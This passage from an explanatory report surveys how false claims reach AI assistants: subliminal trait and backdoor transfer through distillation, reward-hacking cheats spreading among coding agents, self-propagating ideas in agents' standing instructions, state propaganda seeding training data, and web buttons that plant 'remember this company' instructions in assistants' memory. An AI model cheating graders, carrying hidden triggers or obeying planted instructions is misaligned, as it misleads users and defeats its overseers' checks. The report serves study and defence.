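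The experiment's conditions favoured the false claims. Each claim concerned something that did not exist, so the simulated web started with no page about it, much as the real web had none about bixonimania before it was invented. Acceptance also stayed high when the five other agents published nothing, so the promoter's own articles were enough. The experiment is therefore better evidence that claims on planted pages are still accepted after the attacker leaves than that claims persist because other agents copy them.

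Copying could still help an attacker by hiding where a claim came from. An assistant that finds the same statement on five sites may treat them as five sources, even if four are AI rewrites of the first. Bixonimania gained credibility in a similar way when human researchers cited it. If a crawler then collects the copies for training, rewriting them again may not remove the claim. In Graf and colleagues' test, most of the plain commercial claims survived a rewrite.

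### Training on another model's output

Developers often train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model, a process called distillation. It is an inexpensive way to give a small model some of a larger one's abilities. If the teacher's answers contain a false claim about warfarin, the student can learn that claim, as it could from any other text. A developer can search the answers for such claims, but some traits pass to the student through text that never mentions those traits.

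Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the preference passed on when both models came from the same base model but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

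A simplified version of the theory shows why the base model matters. Suppose both models start with weights *θ*, and that training the teacher to like owls changes its weights to *θ* + *d*, where *d* is small. On any given text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A small training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

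*d*ᵀ(*ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*) = *η*|*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so the step cannot move the student's weights against the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, it has a different *J* and the guarantee no longer holds.

Later work has found that a shared base model helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small students on numbers written by teachers with a favourite animal. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control model, and by how much those students exceeded their own matched control:

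| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same design, different starting weights and data order (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Sharing a base model with the teacher did not consistently increase the transfer when the student learned from the teacher's next-word probabilities instead of its finished text. Those probabilities include those for animal names, so the preference is less well hidden. In a related test, leaving out the animal names sharply reduced the transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that different models can also pass on a trait through ordinary text if the questions cover a broad range of subjects.

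Dubiński and colleagues showed that more complicated traits can pass between models that share a base model. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, which is a simple backdoor. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another experiment, a teacher that always tried to cheat at computer chess produced a student that tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both cases the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which someone collecting AI text from the web would not have.

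The students always showed the traits less strongly than their teachers, so a trait might fade over several generations. If the French-speaking teacher followed its rule every time and each student kept the same fraction of its teacher's rate, a second-generation student would follow the rule about 5.5% of the time. That estimate is unreliable, though, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists the survival of traits over repeated distillation as an open question.

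Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on set (LoRA). Tang and colleagues got transfer with full training, but in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect mostly disappeared if the system instructions changed between training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with matching instructions and 12.9% with no system instructions.

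None of these experiments tried to pass on a false medical fact. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier work in which malicious personas passed from teacher model to student model, so a general tendency to give harmful answers may be easier to transmit than a single mistake about warfarin. A company would be most at risk if it built a medical assistant by distilling a corrupted model that shared the assistant's base model, because a search of the training text might find nothing wrong.

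### Agents that read each other's work

The best evidence of copying between agents concerns cheating on programming tasks, not false medical claims. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each programming problem included one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task.

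Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, labeled to show which ones the system had accepted. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The agents seem to have picked up both a method of cheating and apparent permission to use it. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats from the start, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated.

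Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Part of that gap may exist because some problems were probably easier to cheat on, which would have produced both more cheating neighbours and more cheating.

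The habit did not last long outside its original setting. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. When fresh agents took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated if the previous agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat.

A false claim about a drug probably would not spread at anything like these rates. The cheat gave agents a passing score that they could not get through honest work, while a false claim about warfarin gives a medical agent no such advantage. The finding that an official label makes other agents more likely to copy probably transfers better to medicine. A hospital system that marks an agent's summary as "reviewed" after an automatic check could have the same problem.

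Similar copying has occurred in a larger research system. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to get trivial statements past the automatic checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes another case in which bad behaviour seemed to spread "memetically" through a message board, but cautions that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

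### Ideas that agents pass on deliberately

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that come with an instruction to spread them. Pairs of agents met briefly and exchanged messages, then lost their memory of the conversation and kept only their files. Agents that had stored the idea in the file that supplies their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings. When an agent had stored it in an ordinary file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent didn't bring the idea up.

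Ideas often changed as agents retold them. In one chain, a message about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and kept only the invitation to join a chain of minds. An attacker spreading a false drug dose would face the same problem, because an altered dose may no longer do the intended harm. Instructions to copy the text exactly reduced these changes, but they also make a message easier to recognise.

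Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and some models refused to pass on any harmful ideas. The researchers also built a simulated social network, where the ideas failed to spread through posts alone. They then searched Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found attempts but no clear success.

Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, also found little sign of contagion. They classified 673,127 posts and judged 1% to be political propaganda, and some 50 agents wrote about half of those. Only 6.6% of the comments on the propaganda posts were also political propaganda, compared with 2.1% on neutral posts. Humans set up the accounts and may have written some of the content, so Moltbook is an imperfect test of what agents do on their own.

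### A reproduction number for false claims

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, *R*, for the average number of people that one infected person infects. For a false claim among AI systems, a simple version is

*R* = contacts × chance of adoption × chance of passing on

Contacts are the other systems that read one system's output. Each round of copying produces more spreaders than the last if *R* is above 1, and the claim eventually dies out if *R* is below 1. In the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the product of the last two factors was 0.55 for agents with the idea in their standing instructions, so an idea could spread to a growing number of agents if each agent met more than about 1.8 new ones (1/0.55).

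Suppose a false claim about a new drug gets into one assistant, whose answers end up on web pages that ten other AI systems read. Assume that each system has a 30% chance of accepting the claim and, if it does, a 20% chance of repeating it where others will read it. The 30% is close to the 32% that Omar and colleagues found for false medical statements in prompts. The other inputs in this table are invented.

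| Situation | Contacts | Adoption | Passing on | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, few reliable sources | 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The same claim with twice as many readers | 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| The same, after a correction reaches every system | 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Warfarin and ibuprofen | 20 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

If *R* is 0.6, the expected total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 spreaders, including the first. An attacker who planted the claim in 100 separate systems would end up with about 250 spreaders. If *R* is 1.2, the tenth round would produce about six times as many new spreaders as there were at the start. The false claim about warfarin would hardly spread at all.

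*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured *R*, the average number of agents each infected agent infects, in simulated groups and found that a few agents did most of the spreading. *R* also fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. An attacker can do harm even if *R* never exceeds 1, because one popular assistant already reaches millions of people.

Reducing any of the three factors can stop the spread. An operator can reduce contacts by limiting which agents read each other's output, or by keeping unverified AI text out of the document store. Standing instructions are the most important place to guard against agents passing on a false claim or bad habit, given the gap between 55% and 17% in the mind-virus experiment.

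Warnings can reduce adoption, but their wording and timing matter. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' work, a short, specific warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. Yu and colleagues' general reminder to think independently and weigh the evidence only reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 79.7%. In one of Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate's warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Corrections may also need repeating. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) models agents that reject a false claim but become susceptible again once they lose the correction.

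Corrections sent to agents don't remove a trait that a student model has already absorbed in training. Using a teacher with a different base model should weaken most hidden transfer, but it won't stop the student from learning a false claim that the teacher states openly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found hidden transfer in all eight fine-tuning tasks it tested and reports a method that identifies and prevents it without making the student worse at the task.

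## Campaigns already under way by states, companies and activists

Researchers wrote most of the false text in the experiments described so far. Outside the laboratory, the best-documented attempts to influence AI assistants come from states and concern politics, especially Russia's war in Ukraine. These attempts are also relevant to medicine, because a false page about a drug has to pass through the same crawlers, filters and search tools as a false page about a battle.

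### The Pravda network and its purpose

The Pravda network is a group of nearly 300 websites, operated from Moscow, that pose as news outlets for particular countries. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability. A later NewsGuard report, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), gives 6.3 million for 2025.

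NewsGuard says it has confirmed that the network publishes to affect AI models rather than to reach human readers. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describes this purpose as almost certain. The public evidence is circumstantial, though. The network publishes far more than any audience could read, and its English site gives crawlers a full list of its pages, but ordinary news sites also publish such lists for search engines. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating, but not that the network's operators had adopted it.

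The evidence of intent is firmer for a different Russian organisation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a private firm under US, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. Its "Project 2026" called for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to shape how both people and chatbots understand political issues. The leak comprised 73 documents from 2023 to 2026, and some of the planned reference sites were for Armenia, according to Zaikova's summary of the Bloomberg report. The plans don't prove that the project had any effect, and the agency, as a contractor, had reason to impress its client.

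People have also helped the Pravda network without meaning to. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's pages cited in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. An assistant may give more weight to a claim that appears in these places.

### Two audits that disagree

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of responses, gave no answer in 18.22% and debunked it in 48.22%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. NewsGuard normally writes three prompts per claim, which would make 450 responses, and the percentages match 151, 82 and 217 responses out of that total.

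A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) reported a very different result. The researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

The choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap. One of NewsGuard's three prompts asks neutrally about the claim, one assumes that it is true, and one imitates a propagandist who wants help spreading it. The third tests whether a chatbot will write propaganda on request, not whether it misleads ordinary users. NewsGuard gave the German broadcaster DW unpublished figures in which about 16% of cases were wrong answers to neutral or leading prompts. If those figures come from the March audit and the 16%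 is a share of all answers, chatbots would have repeated the false claim to ordinary users 24% of the time and to imitation propagandists 53% of the time. If the 16% is a share of answers to only the first two kinds of prompt, the rates would be 16% and 69%.

Scoring also affects the results. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted some answers as repetitions even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. Outsiders couldn't check this because NewsGuard had not released its full prompts or scoring rules. Alyukov and colleagues were lenient in their own scoring when they did not count as support about ten answers that cited Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting all ten would raise their 5% figure only to about 7%, so this choice explains little of the difference.

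Some audits also treat a refusal as a failure. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Much of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids, rather than successful grooming, explain why chatbots cite Pravda sites. Their evidence is the kind of prompt that produced the citations:

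| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Responses | Responses citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

They reason that successful grooming would have produced citations for every kind of prompt. This is a weak test, because someone who invents a story also creates the data void around it, as the bixonimania team did. The experiment shows that flooding the web did little for the network on subjects that reliable outlets had covered. It provides little evidence about training, since the chatbots could search the web. The sample of 13 prompts is also small, however many times the team repeated them.

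*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes an automated audit that put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 responses. The answers agreed with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time when the questions came from propaganda, and even less often when they were ordinary questions about Ukraine. No model was best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin claims, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

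AI assistants do much worse on questions written to fall into data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets don't mention, such as Russia's supposed capture of a village called Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim it was asked about in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of another 128. But Claude also flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

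Two other audits used claims from known propaganda sources. Demos, a British think tank, analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. About one in six supported or amplified the claim, 31% used it without mentioning its origin, and 52% refuted it, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Marchl and colleagues found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in three of 20 answers to prompts like those an ordinary user might write. They treat this as a sharp deterioration, but with 20 answers the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

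| Audit | Source of the questions | Answers that backed the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine | Under 10% |
| Marchl and colleagues | Ten recent pro-Kremlin claims, ordinary users' wording | 15% (3 of 20) |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI | Claims with no mainstream coverage | 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |

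The audits used different models and definitions, so the order of the rows is only suggestive. It fits the idea that an attacker does best on topics nobody else has written about.

Data voids don't explain all citations of hostile sources. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 responses from four assistants during the 2026 Latvian election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, the opposite of what we would expect if data voids were the cause. Most were openly Russian state media and institutions, and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Exposure did not rise before the vote. The most likely cause is that the assistants look for sources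 in the language of the question, and Russian state outlets publish a great deal in Russian. The answers were generally factual, so the percentages measure exposure to these sources, not the rate of false claims.

### Propaganda in Common Crawl

An assistant can also absorb propaganda in training, which is harder to observe. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the English-language Pravda site. It found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site had been growing, but the crawler also began to copy it much more often. Even if all 40,000 pages had been in a single monthly crawl of about two billion, they would have made up only 0.002% of it.

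To find out whether a model had learned such text, the researchers gave the opening sentence of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model that had not gone through post-training, and checked whether it could supply the rest. They could not do this for most of the Pravda material because the model's training data ended in December 2023. They tried older campaigns instead:

| Text | Presence in Common Crawl | Result |
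|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian state outlet RT on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Site belonging to Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Pages with no article text | Not reproduced |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable pages | Some reproduced almost word for word |

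Like the adverts in Graf and colleagues' study, the Glassbridge articles failed because their text appears only after a browser runs a script.

DFRLab concludes that the Doppelgänger pages probably never got into the model's training data. That is possible, but a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it verbatim, which usually requires many copies in the training data. The RT result shows that the model had learned the article's wording. But a base model continues whatever text it receives, so an assistant built on it might still call the claim false.

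### Is retraining the only remedy?

Developers can reduce or correct ordinary propaganda in a model's weights without the full and very expensive retrain that DFRLab calls the only fix for harmful content. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of a planted preference. Han and colleagues changed single facts by editing a small part of a model's weights, and a developer could use the same method to correct a false one.

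The claim is closer to the truth for a backdoor that nobody has found. Its main support is the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but those documents planted a triggered behaviour, not a political slant. Hu and colleagues found that such behaviours can survive clean post-training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, also cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the effect of particular training text without making the model worse. Still, developers regularly train new models, and the damage would persist after the next one only if the same text got through the filters again.

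DFRLab contrasts this with retrieval, where a company can block the offending site. Blocking is quick but incomplete. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network, according to the technology site The Decoder. GDI tested a list of 191 blocked sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, which is too few to show an effect either way.

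### When media control influences a model by accident

Waight and colleagues argue from six studies, five of them about China, that a government can shape an assistant's answers without trying to. They first collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that removed official sites would miss most of the text.

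The second study tested whether commercial models had learned this wording. Given the first half of a distinctive 20-word phrase, they completed it 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages.

Only the third study changed a model's training. The team took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text, and continued pretraining separate copies on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar events, or on general Chinese web text. They then compared each version's answers about China with the original model's. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable to the government in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. When the team asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles,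 the answer was that China is a democratic country.

The other two kinds of text also made the model more favourable, though less so, which means part of the shift came from training on Chinese text in general. The extra articles also came at the end of training, where they have more influence than they would have had if mixed into the original data. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, by the same team, advises caution for this reason.

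The next two studies tested commercial models for the same pattern. In the fifth, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. Real users' questions gave a similar result. The sixth study covered 37 countries that each have at least 70% of their main language's speakers. The less free a country's press was, the more answers in its language tended to favour its rulers compared with answers in English.

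All of these models were old when the paper came out, so the team repeated the tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5. The pattern held in 38 countries, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. The correlation can't rule out other causes, such as that people who write in a language may see their government differently from people who write about it in English. The team concedes that no single study is conclusive and relies on the fact that all six support the same conclusion.

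None of this amounts to an attack. Good Authority says the team has no evidence that governments tried to influence language models in the past, though it expects some to try. One sign of deliberate targeting is a choice that makes sense only if the publisher meant the text for machines. The operators of Glassbridge put their articles on pages that Common Crawl couldn't read, so they were probably writing for people. The Social Design Agency, by contrast, named chatbots in its plans. The effect on the person reading a chatbot's answer may be the same either way, but only a deliberate attacker will adapt when a developer blocks the text.

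### State media from 136 countries

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports 118 million state media articles in 114 languages in FineWeb, a filtered collection of Common Crawl pages that developers use for training. The count includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, as well as government-controlled outlets, such as RT.

Among English-language state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The increase came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. From late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold, probably because many of them began to refuse crawlers, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. These figures use the 2025 labels for every year. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to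 82%.

The 93% figure is easy to misread, because state media as a whole has become a smaller part of the collection. Its share of all English pages was 0.36% in 2013, peaked at about 0.6% in early 2017 and was 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives the share of all pages that came from controlled outlets:

| Year | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
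|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.36% | 39% | 0.14% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | About 60% | About 0.36% |
| 2025 | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% |

Controlled outlets therefore supply little more of the English web text than in 2013, and about half as much as in 2017. But models are now trained on text from far fewer independent public broadcasters alongside them. These figures exclude private news organisations.

The shares are much larger in some other languages. State media provides 17.8% of all Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. The Chinese figure is only 0.2%, but it counts only pages on the outlets' own sites. Waight and colleagues' 1.64% includes copies on other sites. Known government or news sites accounted for 12% of that 1.64%, which is also about 0.2%.

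Li and colleagues then tested what happens when a model retrieves these articles. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o, 720 questions about which countries 251 disputed territories belong to. When a model answered a question in one country's language using only that country's state media, its answers moved toward that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write for foreign readers. Mixing articles from all the claimant countries made the answers more consistent across languages.

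Retrieving state media made the answers less accurate in 8 of 16 comparisons and more accurate in 2, while retrieving Wikipedia made them more accurate in 7 of 8. But the researchers defined accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia, which gave Wikipedia an advantage. The test also forced the models to read state media, whereas a real search tool would usually offer other sources.

### Companies and activists

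Companies have a simpler motive than states, and their attempts are easier to document. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in later conversations. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, some of them for health and financial sites. This count of attempts doesn't show how often an assistant stored the instruction. If one did, its user might get biased answers for months without connecting them to the button.

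Sellers of medical treatments have also reached assistants through ordinary publishing, as the Simon Fraser University test on stem cells showed. If those clinics were writing only for search engines, they weren't trying to influence assistants, which makes them more like the Chinese newspapers than the Social Design Agency. Either way, a parent with a sick child is exposed to the sales pitch.

Activists who oppose AI aim instead to make the models worse. In January 2026 the technology news site The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project whose organisers said they worked in the AI industry. They asked website owners to link to faulty text, including computer code with subtle errors, so that crawlers would collect it for training. Bulk corruption is an inefficient way to plant a particular falsehood, and a developer that discovers the source can filter out the text. The project probably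 matters more as a sign that people with inside knowledge are willing to help corrupt models.

### Has a hostile state targeted medical answers?

No hostile state is publicly known to have tried to make AI assistants give false medical advice. The nearest cases involve Russian claims about biological laboratories, which appear in both the RT article that Llama had memorised and the prompts that led Copilot to cite Pravda sites. Those claims are accusations against the United States and its partners, not advice about treatment.

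The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because the audits covered wars, elections and leaders and would not have detected a false page about a drug interaction. Medical answers also appear to respond to the same influences. In a small additional study of vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that what public health bodies publish in a language affects models' answers in that language. An attacker could probably mislead patients more easily in a language with few medical pages than in English.

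## From a corrupted medical answer to harm

A false answer that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin can harm a warfarin patient with a sore back only if he sees it, believes it and takes the pills, and his doctor misses the mistake. Even then he will probably be fine, because most people who combine the two drugs for a short time don't have a serious bleed.

Sometimes every step goes wrong even without an attacker. One ChatGPT user was hospitalized with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following advice on eating less salt, according to *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. To judge how much harm an attack could do, we need to estimate how often every step would go wrong.

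### A calculation for one false answer

The expected number of injuries is a product:

injuries = *N* × *c* × *b* × *a* × *u* × *h*

*N* people ask the question, and each gets the corrupted answer with probability *c*. A person who sees it believes it with probability *b*, and a person who believes it acts on it with probability *a*. There is a probability *u* that nobody intervenes. If nobody does, the act has a probability *h* of causing an injury that would not otherwise have happened.

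Surveys give rough values for two of these. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports Gallup's finding that 33% of people who had recently asked AI about health trust its answers. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 42% of those who had asked AI about physical health did not follow up with a professional.

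The added risk, *h*, is 0.024 × 1/12, or 0.002, assuming that 2.4% of warfarin patients have a serious bleed each year, that ibuprofen doubles the risk, and that the patient takes it for a month. The table covers 100,000 people on warfarin who ask an assistant about ibuprofen after an attacker has changed the assistant's system instructions.

| Step | Probability | Basis | People remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
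| Person asks | | Assumption | 100,000 |
| Corrupted answer appears | 0.60 | GPT-4o in Yang and colleagues' experiment | 60,000 |
| Person believes it | 0.33 | Raynes and Maese | 19,800 |
| Person acts on it | 0.50 | Assumption | 9,900 |
| Nobody intervenes | 0.42 | KFF | About 4,160 |
| Act causes an injury | 0.002 | Assumption | About 8 |

The result is about eight extra serious bleeds. If the attacker has only planted a false web page, the corrupted answer might appear 0.2% of the time, based on the earlier rough estimate for retrieval. That would mean one extra bleed for every 3.6 million people who ask. The number of bleeds therefore depends far more on the attacker's access than on anything the surveys measure.

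The survey figures are only stand-ins. People who trust an answer are probably less likely than the average user to check it with a doctor, which would raise the total. People also act on answers they only half trust. Only 4% of Gallup's recent users strongly trusted AI health information, yet 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. (Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, but it also found that only a quarter of adults had used AI for health information at all, and 14% of a quarter is about 9 million people.)

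A survey by eHealth, a company that sells health insurance online, suggests a much higher total. It found that almost two-thirds of people who had asked AI for medical advice had acted on it without consulting a doctor, according to Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users*. Replacing the belief, action and intervention steps with 0.65 gives 78 bleeds instead of eight. That is probably too high, because someone who asked 50 questions and acted on only one answer would count toward the two-thirds.

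An attacker would find it hard to raise every factor at once, because more dangerous advice does more damage when someone follows it, but more people will doubt it. Ibuprofen suits an attacker better than most drugs because people can buy it without a prescription, so a pharmacist may never see the combination.

### Whether people believe false health advice

A chatty manner makes people trust a chatbot's false health claims more. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this on 477 adults in an experiment reported in the news in September 2026. Participants thought they were testing a new health assistant called Aida, but they all saw the same scripted conversation, according to the Russian online newspaper Vek. One version of Aida made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. The other version did none of this.

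People trusted the chatty version more because they were less inclined to think of it as a cold machine incapable of judgement. They did not think it was more accurate or objective.

Liao and Sundar also varied whether participants could check the claims. A "verify" button that did not work made almost no difference. People who did check found the information much less credible, but when checking was optional, only 61 of 122 did so. The experiment measured trust, not action, so it doesn't give a value for *a*. It also tested checking only on false claims, so it doesn't show whether the button would also make people doubt true answers.

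Access to a search engine may not help much either. Yazan (2026) found that people kept relying on a chatbot even when they could search the web, and that whether they checked its answers depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots. A warm style again increased agreement with wrong answers. Consulting additional AI sources predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not. A second assistant would help less if both assistants retrieved the same false page from an attacker.

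Users may notice that an answer is wrong. In *But it sounded confident*, people often recognised inaccurate medical advice, and accuracy affected their trust more than tone or disclaimers did. An attacker would choose a false claim that sounds right, so people might catch it less often.

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* gives the best figure for belief, from a test of general knowledge. When advice presented as coming from a language model contradicted a participant's answer, the participant switched 58.3% of the time. The advice was right only about 62% of the time, so people ended up no more accurate than before. Using 0.58 for belief in the warfarin calculation would raise the total from eight bleeds to about 15, but people may be more careful about their health than about trivia.

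### Whether clinicians catch it

Consulting a doctor helps only if the doctor notices the error. In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians in Pakistan worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some received error-free recommendations, while others received recommendations with serious planted mistakes. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and those who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

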